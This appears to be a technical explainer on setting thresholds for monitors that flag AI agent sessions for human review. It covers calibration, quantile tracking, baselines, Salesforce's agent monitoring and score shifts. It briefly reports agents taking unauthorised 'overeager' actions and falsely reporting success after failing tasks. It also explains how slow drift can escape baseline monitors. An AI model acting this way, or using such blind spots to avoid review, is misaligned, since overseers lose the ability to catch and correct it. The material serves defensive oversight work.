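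The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company has only one. Suppose it collects 199 sessions and sets the cut-off just above the highest score. There is a 37% chance that the actual false positive rate is above 0.5%, and a 10% chance it is above 1.15%. In the second case, reviewers would face more than 1,150 honest sessions a week instead of 500.

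Schirmer and colleagues also give a stronger version. For each possible cut-off t, it computes an upper confidence bound U(t), a value that the true false positive rate exceeds with a probability of at most δ. It then picks the lowest t for which

U(t) ≤ ε.

With δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to a cut-off that meets the target. If no calibration session reaches the cut-off, the set must contain at least 598 sessions. This is because, if the true false-alarm rate were 0.5% or more, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n sessions would be at most 0.995^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 598.

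The "rule of three" is an approximation: if an event never occurs in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 / n. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests fraud detection for agents that make payments. Its detector raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate texts, so the paper uses this rule to report a false positive rate of at most 3.8% instead of zero.

The next table compares the two guarantees for a 0.5% target. The detection rates are the typical results for the running example's monitor, whose ideal cut-off would catch 66% of bad sessions.

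| Honest calibration sessions | False alarms allowed (average guarantee) | Typical detection rate | False alarms allowed (95% guarantee) | Typical detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 62% | impossible | |
| 600 | 2 | 65% | 0 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 9 | 66% | 4 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 49 | 66% | 38 | 63% |

(The 95% column uses exact binomial probabilities. The general-purpose bound in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments is slightly stricter, and would allow 35 false alarms in the last row.)

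With 600 sessions, the stronger guarantee makes the company miss about a quarter of the bad sessions it could otherwise catch. That seems a lot to give up for certainty about the number of false alarms, since the worst outcome is some overworked reviewers. The stronger guarantee makes more sense where each false alarm does real damage, such as when a flag shuts down an agent in the middle of a database update.

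### What happened when researchers tried it

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker model, Mistral-7B, worked through problems step by step while a separate model scored each step. Claude got 90% of the problems right and Mistral got 26%. The false alarm rates stayed within their targets, and the average version caught more wrong solutions than the 95% version, consistent with the table above. Both versions raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution.

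The main competitor, the e-valuator, is a more elaborate monitor that learns a separate estimate for every step. One version of it caught more wrong solutions than any other monitor at strict targets, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. It also raised its alarms much later. A single cut-off is therefore a reasonable choice, though it ignores any tendency for scores to drift during a session.

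The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. With a scorer trained specifically for one set of harmful answers, the monitors caught nearly all of them. With a general-purpose safety model, they caught less than 80% of the harmful answers in conversations where testers tried to provoke such answers. Another score, the solver's own confidence in each word it wrote, takes almost no extra computation. At a false alarm target of about 30%, it caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate scorer.

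The strictest target in these comparisons was 5%, ten times the company's target of 0.5%. At the company's target, the cut-off depends on the few honest cases that look most suspicious, and those may be unusual in ways that a larger sample would reveal. The formula still holds at 0.5%, but the detection rates may not carry over.

Another experiment shows how a guarantee that holds on average can fail in a particular case. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained monitors to predict, while an agent is still working, whether it will fail its task. They set each threshold using successful past runs, with a false alarm target of 10%. On one benchmark of customer-service tasks, all 18 monitors exceeded the target on new runs, with average rates between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on how far ahead the monitors had to predict. All 18 used the same calibration runs and the same test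 runs, so one unlucky draw could explain most of the excess. But a company that calibrates only once also depends on a single draw, and every monitor it calibrates on that sample will share the error.

### Limiting misses instead

The same method can limit the miss rate. The overseer collects known bad sessions and picks the highest cut-off at which the share missed, corrected as before, stays below the target. According to Schirmer and colleagues, no earlier monitoring tool for language models came with such a guarantee. Just four bad sessions are enough to keep misses below 20% on average, and 14 with none missed are enough to do so with 95% confidence.

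An overseer can set only one of the two error rates, though, unless the scores separate good sessions from bad ones almost perfectly. To miss at most 20% of bad sessions, the example company would have to lower its cut-off to about 2.16. It would then wrongly flag about 1,550 sessions a week, three times as many as its reviewers can read.

Typical bad sessions are also hard to find. Most of the bad sessions a company knows about are ones its monitor flagged, so they score above the current cut-off. A miss rate measured on them would be close to zero, whatever the true rate. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions partly avoid this problem, because they include some that an employee refused to approve. The company could get a fairer sample by reviewing random sessions, but at a base rate of 0.02% it would have to read about 70,000 to find 14 bad ones.

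### Tied scores

The calibration formula assumes that the overseer can move the cut-off in small steps, but many monitors give only a few distinct scores. Suppose the company's monitor gave whole numbers from 1 to 10, and 2% of honest sessions got a 10. A cut-off of 10 would flag about 2,000 honest sessions a week and anything higher would flag none, so the company could not get a false positive rate of 0.5%.

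Besides their main monitors, Huang and colleagues built simpler ones that assign each moment of an agent's run to one of a small number of states, each with a fixed risk score. People can inspect these more easily. But in 25 of 48 training runs of one such design, the calibrated threshold was higher than every score the monitor could produce, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

The researchers traced the cause in a related design, using web-browsing tasks. They had 136 successful runs for calibration, and with a 10% target at most 12 of these could exceed the threshold. In every case, however, between 15 and 62 of them had reached the riskiest state and so shared the top score. Flagging that state would have exceeded the target, and no other state scored higher. The main monitors gave nearly every run a different score and didn't have this problem. The silent monitors ranked risky runs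 above safe ones almost as well as the main monitors did, so a standard accuracy figure would not have shown that they would never raise an alarm.

Rounding can hide the fault. The threshold has to be a tiny amount above the tied score, but the original calculation rounded that amount away. Several monitors therefore flagged the tied runs and appeared to catch more failures than they could have while meeting the target. The simplest check is to count how many calibration cases the final threshold flags.

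One remedy is a finer score. When Huang and colleagues allowed more states on another benchmark, the number of silent monitors fell from 13 out of 24 to one, while ranking quality hardly changed. A monitor that gives whole numbers can score each case several times and average the results, as Pramod and colleagues do. Another remedy is to flag a random subset of the tied cases. The example company could flag a random quarter of the sessions that score 10 to reach exactly 0.5%, but it would then treat sessions with the same score differently, which gives up one of the main attractions of an absolute threshold.

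Srivastava and Paul wanted their system to block at most 1% of honest sessions, but the only cut-off that kept strictly below this would have blocked nothing. They chose to miss the target and use the next cut-off down, which blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of honest sessions in three replications. They allowed no excess in calibration for the lower threshold that sends a session to a reviewer, where a cut-off that is slightly too high still catches something.

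### Several detectors at once

Overseers often run more than one detector, and each adds its own false alarms, so a reviewer may see many more honest sessions than one detector's false alarm rate would suggest. If seven detectors each flag 10% of honest sessions independently, the chance that at least one flags a given honest session is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. Srivastava and Paul measured 47% for their seven detectors, which suggests that the false alarms overlapped only a little.

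With seven detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the example company would wrongly flag about 3,450 sessions a week. It could divide the 0.5% allowance among the detectors, giving each about 0.07%, but that would raise each cut-off to about 3.19. If only one detector can recognise a particular kind of bad session, the chance of catching such a session would then drop from 66% to 42%.

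Srivastava and Paul instead combine the detectors' results into one score and fit a single cut-off to it. In three replications with a target of 10%, the system flagged 6.5%, 7.6% and 7.2% of honest sessions. The detectors therefore share one allowance of false alarms, which seems right, since they also share the reviewers' time. Adding a detector makes the others catch less, even if it is free to run, because its false alarms push up the common cut-off.

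The system kept to the allowance, but for eight of the twenty kinds of fraud in the benchmark, it flagged fraudulent sessions no more often than honest ones. Overcharging is the clearest case. Fraudulent sellers in the benchmark charge 15% to 70% more than they quoted, but honest prices also change, and nearly 5% of honest purchases cost more than 1.45 times the quote. Calibration set the tolerance at 1.45 times the quote, and the system caught 3% of the overcharging. Catching more would mean refusing an estimated one-fifth of legitimate purchases. The traffic is artificial, though based on real payment data, and each kind of fraud has only about 30 cases, so the figures are rough. They still illustrate a general limit of calibrating a threshold on honest cases, which controls how many honest cases are flagged but does not guarantee that bad ones will be caught.

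Loosening the threshold helped the system catch more fraud, but it required a larger allowance. The system caught 26% of all fraud with an allowance of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. The lack of any gain between 5% and 10% may be another effect of having few distinct scores.

### What a fixed standard is good for

An absolute threshold treats the same act the same way every week. Under a top-500 rule, whether the company flags a session depends partly on how suspicious the other sessions were. This may matter little if a flag only prompts someone to read the record, but it matters more if a flag stops the work. A user whose agent has been blocked can reasonably expect to learn which rule it broke, and being told that the session looked worse than most that week doesn't explain that. A fixed rule also helps the agent look for a permitted way to finish the task.

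With an absolute threshold, the number of flags is also informative, whereas a top-500 list always has 500. In 95% of weeks, chance moves the company's usual 513 flags by no more than about 44 in either direction. If the number of bad sessions jumped from 20 to 200, the company would see about 632 flags and know something had changed before anyone read a session.

This alarm is fairly insensitive, however. If bad sessions doubled from 20 to 40, the expected number of flags would rise by only 13, well within the normal variation. Bad sessions would have to more than quadruple for a single week's count to stand out. The company also can't tell from the count whether its agents are behaving worse or honest work has started to look more suspicious. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged sessions to find out.

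The main drawback is that nothing limits the reviewers' workload. If the company's agents went from running 100,000 sessions a week to 300,000, with everything else unchanged, the same cut-off would flag about 1,540 sessions, and the reviewers would still have time to read only 500. They could let a queue build up, or they could read the 500 highest-scored sessions, which would make the threshold relative in practice.

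A fixed false positive rate can also be unaffordable from the start. In Srivastava and Paul's payment data, the median payment was $0.007, and they assume that a human review costs $1. Running their calibrated system on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents per review, the system would have cost more than the payments were worth. They conclude that people should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review each suspicious payment. The problem disappears for payments of several dollars or more.

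The other drawback is the dependence on calibration. A new model, tool or kind of customer can make new sessions differ from the calibration set, and the formula doesn't detect this. Recalibrating by confirming 600 honest sessions at $20 each costs $12,000, more than a week's review budget, and with the 95% guarantee the resulting cut-off typically catches only 48% of bad sessions.

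## Setting a relative threshold

Ranking sessions requires only their scores and the number of sessions to review, so it needs no calibration on labelled sessions. Comparing an agent with its peers or its own past takes more preparation, because someone has to decide which behaviour counts as normal.

### Ranking a finished batch

The example company's overseer can draw up the weekly list in five steps:

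1. Choose the batch, such as all sessions that ended between Monday and Sunday.
2. Remove sessions that people already know about, such as security tests.
3. Sort the rest by score.
4. Take the top k, here 500.
5. If several sessions tie for the last places, draw among them by lot.

The second step is easy to forget. If the security team ran 400 mock attacks in a week and all of them got very high scores, the attacks would fill 400 of the 500 places. Reviewers would then find about nine bad sessions in the other 100 places, instead of 13.

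When scores are whole numbers, a random draw among tied sessions may decide many of the places on the list. If 300 sessions score 10 and 900 score 9, a list of 500 includes all 300 and a random 200 of the 900. If the company broke ties by taking the earliest sessions instead, nobody would read a session that scored 9 on a Sunday. Ties caused some of the calibrated monitors to flag nothing, but this can't happen with a ranking, which always flags k sessions.

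The length of the batch matters when bad sessions come in bursts. A daily list of 71 sessions uses the same budget as a weekly list of 500, and finds about as many bad sessions if they are spread evenly. If 200 bad sessions all happen on a Tuesday, the weekly list would include about 126 of them and Tuesday's list only 67. But the daily reviewers would see on Wednesday that nearly everything on their list was bad, and could ask for more time at once. The company could get some of both advantages by using shorter daily lists and keeping part of the week's budget in reserve.

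### A cut-off for a live stream

A monitor that has to act during a session can take its cut-off from a recent batch. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo for monitoring logons by staff and automated services. The cut-off is the 1 − k/N quantile of recent scores, where k is the number of alerts a team can review a day and N is the number of cases the system scores a day. For the example company, this is again about 2.585. Above a second, higher cut-off, the system can take some actions automatically.

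Another option is to adjust the cut-off after every session. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call this quantile tracking. The update is

new cut-off = old cut-off + η × (e − α),

where e is 1 if the session got a flag and 0 if it didn't, α is the target share of flags, and η is a step size. With α = 0.005 and η = 0.1, each flag raises the cut-off by 0.0995 and each unflagged session lowers it by 0.0005. Five sessions might go like this:

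| Session | Cut-off before | Score | Flag? | Cut-off after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5850 | 0.4 | no | 2.5845 |
| 2 | 2.5845 | 2.1 | no | 2.5840 |
| 3 | 2.5840 | 2.9 | yes | 2.6835 |
| 4 | 2.6835 | 2.6 | no | 2.6830 |
| 5 | 2.6830 | −0.3 | no | 2.6825 |

Session 4 would have been flagged if it had come just before session 3. It takes 199 unflagged sessions to undo the rise from one flag, so the cut-off stays level only if one session in 200 is flagged, which is the 0.5% target.

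To see why the share of flags tends to the target, add up the updates over T sessions. The total change in the cut-off is η × (number of flags − α × T), and therefore

(number of flags) / T − α = (last cut-off − first cut-off) / (η × T).

The cut-off stays within limits. Once it is above every possible score, no sessions are flagged and the cut-off falls, and once it is below every possible score, every session is flagged and the cut-off rises. The numerator on the right therefore stays within limits as T grows, and the difference shrinks towards zero. If all scores lie between −b and b and the cut-off starts at zero, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the difference is at most (b + η) / (ηT). This bound holds for any sequence of scores, even one chosen by an adversary.

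In practice the number of flags is very steady. If the cut-off ended the week half a point away from where it started, the weekly count would be only five flags away from 500. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) gives a formula for the typical variation when scores are independent and their distribution is stable. In the running example, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of about two flags, compared with 22 for a fixed cut-off. The cut-off would typically vary by about 0.13 in either direction, which would reduce the share of bad sessions caught only slightly, from 66% to about 65%.

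But the guarantee covers only how many sessions get flagged, so flagging one session in 200 at random would also satisfy it. Atarmla also calculates how little a tracker reacts to a lasting change. If all scores rise by δ and stay there, the tracker produces about δ/η extra flags in total, however long the change lasts. In the example, a one-point rise produces ten extra flags, after which the weekly count returns to 500.

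The step size, η, is a compromise. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the highest recent score. But their examples have targets of 10% and 20%. At a target of 0.5%, this rule would raise the company's cut-off by nearly half a point after each flag. Even with η = 0.1, ten flags in quick succession would raise the cut-off by a point. The detection rate would fall from 66% to 28%, and the cut-off would take at least 1,990 unflagged sessions, more than three hours of traffic, to recover.

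A smaller step reduces these jumps but makes the cut-off adapt more slowly. The step can also shrink over time. *Sequential online subsampling for thinning experimental designs* (2020) describes a version in which the cut-off converges to the exact quantile if scores are independent and come from one distribution. After enough sessions, though, this cut-off hardly moves, so it is close to an absolute threshold.

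### Comparing an agent with its peers

Work that looks dangerous, such as the database maintenance that scores one point higher than other work, can take too many of the top places in a ranking by raw score. If maintenance made up a tenth of the company's honest sessions and a tenth of its bad ones, honest maintenance sessions would take about 305 of the 500 places, and reviewers would find between 11 and 12 bad sessions instead of 13. The overseer can avoid this by subtracting the average for each type of work from its scores before ranking them. Ranking the differences also keeps the reviewers' workload fixed, unlike a rule such as flagging every session more than three standard deviations above the average for its type.

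Subtracting the average for maintenance agents is right only if maintenance looks more dangerous than it is. If these agents do cause more damage, the subtraction removes a difference that reviewers should care about.

The simplest way to form groups is by job. Ghantasala and colleagues compare users in the same role on counts such as the number of applications, browsers and IP addresses they use. Groups can also be based on behaviour. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Millie Huang, 2026) describes a trial that used k-means, a clustering method, to group AI agents by more than 30 features, including which data an agent reads and how it words its database queries. Agents that deviated strongly were candidates for review. Grouping by behaviour risks putting agents with the same bad habit in a group of their own, where the habit is normal.

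*ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks on computers, compares behaviour with the most similar known case and with harmless cases of the same type. It instructs the language model that judges the result to treat a mismatch as an anomaly only if the behaviour that differs itself looks suspicious.

When several agents work on one task, each agent can be compared with the others in their shared conversation. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) converts each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, averages these lists to get the theme of the discussion, and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. An honest agent with a different role, such as a tester among programmers, might also be far from the average.

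### Small groups hide their outliers

Measuring distance in standard deviations fails in small groups. Among n cases, no case can be more than

(n − 1) / √n

standard deviations above the average, a limit that Statistics by Jim gives as a warning about small datasets. For ten agents it is 2.85, so a rule that flags agents at 3 standard deviations can never flag any of them, whatever they do. The group needs at least 11 agents.

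The reason is that an extreme case also increases the standard deviation. Suppose one agent is a distance D above the group's average. The other n − 1 agents must then be below the average by D in total. Their squared distances add up to at least D² / (n − 1), which happens when they are all equal. Adding the outlier's own D² gives a sum of at least D² × n / (n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance, and its square root, the standard deviation, is at least D × √n / (n − 1). The outlier's distance in standard deviations is therefore at most (n − 1) / √n. (Some software divides by n instead of n − 1. The limit for ten agents is then exactly 3, and an agent reaches it only if the other nine are identical.)

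For example, suppose nine maintenance agents have average scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and a tenth has an average of 5. The tenth is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. If its average were 50, it would still be only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean.

Using the median solves this. Ghantasala and colleagues measure the distance as

(agent's value − group median) / (1.4826 × MAD + ε).

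The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the absolute differences between the agents' values and the group median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In the example, the median is 1.05 and the MAD is 0.15, so the tenth agent has a distance of nearly 18. A single outlier hardly affects either the median or the MAD.

The small number ε prevents division by zero, which would otherwise happen whenever more than half the group have the same value. If nine agents had no failed logins and the tenth had one, the MAD would be zero and a tiny ε would give that single failure a huge score. Basing ε on the smallest difference that matters is safer.

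The overseer can also leave the agent out of its own comparison group and measure its distance from the other nine. That distance has no upper limit, but nine agents give only a rough estimate of the spread. An honest agent would exceed 3 standard deviations about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.13% in a large group.

A third remedy is a cut-off that depends on the size of the group. *NIST's Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a test for one outlier in roughly normal data. For ten agents and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the cut-off is about 2.18 standard deviations above the mean, which the tenth agent easily exceeds. But if the company ran the test on 1,000 such groups, it would get about 50 false alarms each time. NIST recommends other tests if there may be more than one outlier, and the Grubbs test can miss several similar outliers altogether.

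### Comparing an agent with its own past

An agent's own history is useful when no other agent does the same work. The overseer has to decide how much history to use, what to do about new agents, and which sessions to leave out.

A short baseline period adapts quickly but gives a noisy average, and a long one may include work the agent no longer does. Ghantasala and colleagues use 14 days by default and recalculate the baseline daily. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It also recommends investigating slow responses and errors automatically, sending unusual behaviour to a person, and alerting staff immediately to anything relevant to security.

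A new agent has no history to compare it with. Ghantasala and colleagues start from the average of its group and gradually replace it with the agent's own:

baseline = n / (n + κ) × own average + κ / (n + κ) × group average.

Here n is the number of past cases and κ controls how quickly the agent's own history outweighs the group's average. Suppose κ is 50, the group's average score is 1 and a new agent's average is 2. After 10 sessions the agent's baseline is 1.17, and after 200 it is 1.8. The system also waits for a minimum amount of history before it treats anything as new for a user, since otherwise it would treat everything as new.

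Bad sessions can distort the baseline, so Ghantasala and colleagues leave out flagged cases until someone has reviewed them, then put the harmless ones back. This doesn't keep out bad sessions that are never flagged, which are a particular problem when behaviour changes slowly.

Suppose an agent's daily average score normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and then starts rising by 0.05 a day. After 60 days it has risen by three points, the whole gap between honest and bad sessions in the running example. But on a typical day during the rise, the score is only about 1.3 standard deviations above its 14-day baseline.

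A faster rise isn't much easier to flag once it has lasted two weeks. Today's value is then 7.5 daily steps above the average of the previous 14 days, and the standard deviation of those 14 equally spaced values is about 4.2 steps. Apart from daily noise, today's value is therefore at most about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, however steep the rise. The limit is about the same with 30 days. If a steep rise doesn't trigger a flag in its first days, it may never trigger one.

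A baseline can reveal a change too small to cross a fixed limit, but a regularly updated baseline can also absorb that change. This qualifies AWS's advice that static alerts catch obvious failures while baselines catch gradual ones. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, also argues that statistical baselines catch sudden deviations but may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists. Comparing the agent with a fixed earlier period as well, such as its first month, would reveal the gradual change, although a person would have to judge whether there was a good reason for it.

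No cleverer rule fully avoids the problem. Atarmla considers a monitor that must tolerate honest scores drifting by up to v per step in either direction. Misbehaviour that raises the score by up to 2v per step can then go unnoticed, because it may coincide with an honest fall of v, leaving a net rise of at most v, which is within the tolerated drift.

Baselines can also cover how agents interact. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking how often agents message each other, how many errors each pair produces, and whether agents start communicating along new paths.

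### Salesforce's customer-built agents

Salesforce, a business software company, lets customers build their own agents on its Agentforce platform. The conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes how the company's security team looks for abuse of these agents without reading customers' prompts. An online summary of the talk, with the same title, gives most of the details.

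More than 12,000 agents are active on a typical day, and each follows its customer's own logic, so a fixed description of normal behaviour would not fit them all. The system instead compares activity with three baselines, for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It looks at how often an agent queries the database, how much of the data it reads, and whether it opens rarely used or sensitive fields. It measures how far the activity is from each baseline in standard deviations, then combines the three results. According to the speakers, agents are more predictable than people, so an agent's baseline produces fewer false alarms than a user's.

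At Salesforce, fewer than 30 of about 1.8 million prompts a day lead to an alert that someone needs to investigate, which is fewer than one in 60,000. At that rate, the example company would flag fewer than two sessions a week, so it could catch at most two of its 20 bad ones. The comparison is loose, since a session can contain many prompts and abuse may be much rarer at Salesforce. The number of alerts is also low partly because the team tuned its detection to produce a chosen volume of them. The summary gives no detection rate, so we can't tell how much abuse the system misses.

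The team expected attackers to write complex database queries, so it built a measure of each query's complexity. It dropped the measure because the agents write the queries themselves. Simple counts worked better. The team also kept the scoring method simple so that a language model could explain each alert accurately to an investigator.

New agents produce many false alarms in their first 14 days, and the speakers advise warning analysts about this. The problem is larger where agents are short-lived. If a company replaced each agent after ten weeks, a fifth of its agents would be in this period at any time.

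Salesforce's early logs recorded what had happened but not which agent had done it, so the company couldn't build a baseline for each agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, similarly concludes that a detailed log doesn't necessarily contain the evidence an analyst needs.

In the pilot the speakers described, alerts arrived 12 to 24 hours late. The team planned to score sessions as they happened and stop the most extreme ones automatically, but only after testing the system against staged attacks.

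### Unusual is not the same as bad

All these methods assume that bad behaviour is unusual. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on teams of agents solving escape-room puzzles. It compared 25 anomaly detectors on 17,180 labelled actions, about 20% of them wrong. The table shows the best AUC for each amount of labelled data. The last column converts this AUC into a detection rate at a 0.5% false positive rate, assuming two bell curves of equal width, as in the running example.

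| What the detector learns from | Best AUC | Approximate detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 | 1% |
| Correct actions only | 0.70 | 3% |
| Some labels, with 5% of the errors labelled | 0.80 | 8% |
| All labels | 0.88 | 18% |
| (Running example) | 0.98 | 66% |

A detector given only examples of normal work would find less than one of the example company's 20 bad sessions. But the errors in this benchmark are honest mistakes, and deliberate misuse may stand out more. The benchmark's errors are also common. GPT-4.1 was wrong more than half the time on one type of step, so an error was the normal result there. Detectors given no examples of errors were often worse at spotting mistakes that ruined a puzzle than mistakes that didn't.

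Evidence from real attacks is not much better. Ghantasala and colleagues tried a reduced version of their method on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a team of security testers. The reduced version reached an AUC of 0.73, while two simple baselines reached 0.76. They therefore don't claim that their method detects attacks better than existing methods.

Harmless behaviour can also be unusual, so Ghantasala and colleagues use information about the organisation to filter out activity such as end-of-quarter processing, planned migrations and the work of teams that use many applications. These filters could also let through a harmful session that takes place during a planned migration.

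These results concern scores that measure only how unusual a case is. A ranking can instead use scores from a monitor that judges whether an action is harmful, as in the running example. Only the threshold is then relative, and unusual honest work is less of a problem.

### What a ranking gives reviewers, and what it costs

The main advantage of a top-500 list is that the workload stays the same even if traffic triples, though reviewers then read a smaller share of the total. A ranking also doesn't need scores with a fixed meaning. If a new version of the monitor doubled every score, or squared a set of positive scores, the list would stay the same. A rule based on standard deviations from the average might flag different sessions after squaring, because squaring stretches the gaps at the top.

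Reviewers can start with the highest scores, so they lose little if they run out of time. A quiet week still produces 500 flags, but the order helps reviewers decide when to stop. The first 100 sessions normally contain about nine bad ones, and the chance that they contain none is below one in 10,000. Reviewers who can reliably recognise bad sessions therefore have good reason to stop if they find none in those 100, which saves $8,000. They would still know nothing about kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor scores low.

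Each week, the company should record the score of the last session on the list, because this score can reveal a bad week when the length of the list can't. If the number of bad sessions rose from 20 to 200, the score would rise from about 2.585 to about 2.67, which is outside its normal range.

The moving cutoff also makes the standard inconsistent. In stable conditions, a session that scores 2.6 gets onto the list about five weeks in six. In the week with 200 bad sessions, the same session wouldn't get onto it.

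## What happens to each threshold when the work changes

A company may switch its agents to a new model, give them longer tasks, replace the monitor, or take on customers who phrase their requests differently. Any of these changes can shift the scores of honest sessions, the scores of bad sessions, or the number of bad sessions. An absolute threshold is most sensitive to where the honest scores lie, while a relative threshold, which ranks sessions against each other, depends mainly on the gap between honest and bad scores.

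### Where shifts come from

A monitor calibrated on one agent model can give meaningless scores on another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applied monitors calibrated on healthy runs of one small model to another model doing matching tasks. The AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.89 after the monitors were recalibrated on the second model's own healthy runs.

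New tools can have a similar effect. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on four kinds of work and tested them on a fifth, in which every tool was new. One detector relied partly on how often an agent called each tool seen in training. With new tools, these counts were all zero, which the detector had learned to treat as a sign of an attack. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 12–32% to 50–72%, depending on the kind of work.

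Replacing the model behind a monitor can change the monitor's scores in unexpected ways. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, put a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, behind Claude Code's permission classifier. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the new model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the classifier's second stage, and the program treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

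The base rate can also vary between tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents that fail a task report success anyway. The agents did so in 3% of failures on one set of telecom customer-service tasks, and in 45–48% on other customer-service tasks in the same benchmark.

### A shift of half a point

Suppose the example company's agents start doing work that looks a little more dangerous, and the scores of honest sessions rise by 0.5 while those of bad sessions stay the same. The absolute threshold of 2.576 is now 2.076 standard deviations above the honest average, so its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.9%. It flags about 1,900 sessions a week and still catches 66% of the bad ones.

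Under the top-500 rule, the review workload stays the same, but honest sessions push some of the bad ones off the list. The score needed to make the list rises from about 2.585 to 3.08, and the detection rate falls to 47%.

The absolute threshold seems to do better, but only if reviewers read all 1,900 flagged sessions. If they read a random 500, they reach three or four bad sessions a week instead of 13, which is about 26% of the flagged bad sessions and 17% of all bad sessions. Reading the flags in order of arrival is no better, and the delay keeps growing. After ten weeks, reviewers would have reached only the flags from week three.

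If reviewers read the highest scores first, they find 47% of the bad sessions, the same share as with the top-500 rule, because the threshold has become relative in practice.

The company could also pay for more reviews. Reading the whole queue instead of only the top 500 flags would cost about $28,000 more a week and find four more bad sessions, at a cost of about $7,000 per session found. If catching a bad session prevents $10,000 of damage, the extra reviews are worth the money on average, although the lowest-scored 400 or so flags would not be worth reading.

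Other shifts give different results:

| Change in scores | Sessions above 2.576 | Share of bad sessions above 2.576 | Share of bad sessions in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 513 | 66% | 66% |
| Honest up 0.5 | 1,908 | 66% | 47% |
| Honest and bad up 0.5 | 1,911 | 82% | 66% |
| Honest and bad down 0.5 | 114 | 47% | 66% |
| Honest down 0.5 | 118 | 66% | 82% |
| Bad down 0.5 | 509 | 47% | 47% |

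If scores for both kinds of session shift by the same amount, for instance because a new version of the monitor is half a point harsher about everything, the ranking stays the same and a relative threshold flags the same sessions. With an absolute threshold, reviewers get too many sessions to review if scores rise. If scores fall, reviewers have little to do and more bad sessions get through, which is probably worse because a short queue doesn't prompt complaints that would reveal the problem.

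If scores fall only for bad sessions, both rules miss more of them, by the same amount, and neither gives an obvious sign of it. The absolute threshold flags 509 sessions instead of 513, and reviewers find about nine bad ones a week instead of 13. Ordinary variation would hide that drop for roughly a month. Even then, reviewers couldn't tell from the drop alone whether the rule was missing more bad sessions or there were fewer to find, since they would also find nine if the number of bad sessions had fallen from 20 to 14.

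### One permission classifier on different work

A classifier's error rates can depend heavily on the work. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to block actions that the user didn't authorise. Anthropic measured 0.4% false positives and 17% misses. In an independent test on 253 actions in April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues measured 19.8% and 81.0% (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026).

The two tests used very different cases. Anthropic measured its false positive rate on ordinary tool calls by its own staff, most of which were presumably well within what the user wanted. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They placed the permitted targets among similar-looking ones that the agent had to leave alone. The requests varied in how direct the instruction was, how many targets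 it covered, and whether it concerned a test system or a live one.

The labels differ too. Each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions counts as dangerous because a person objected to it. Ji and colleagues used a fixed answer key that allowed only targets with the right ticket number, owner and environment. A language model labelled each action by comparing it with the key, and its labels matched human labels on 44 of the 50 actions checked by hand.

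Part of the 81% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. Agents made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones. On Anthropic's figures, a block multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 200, but here it left them practically unchanged. No threshold, absolute or relative, can fix a monitor that doesn't separate the two groups. The classifier missed fewer unauthorised actions on live systems than on test systems (75% instead of 88%) but wrongly blocked far more authorised ones (35% instead of 9%), much as if someone had lowered a threshold.

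Yang, Zhou and colleagues later found the reason by running the same requests through newer versions of Claude Code and through two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The permission checkers missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, some requests asked the agent to clean up "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to clean up only the user's own jobs.

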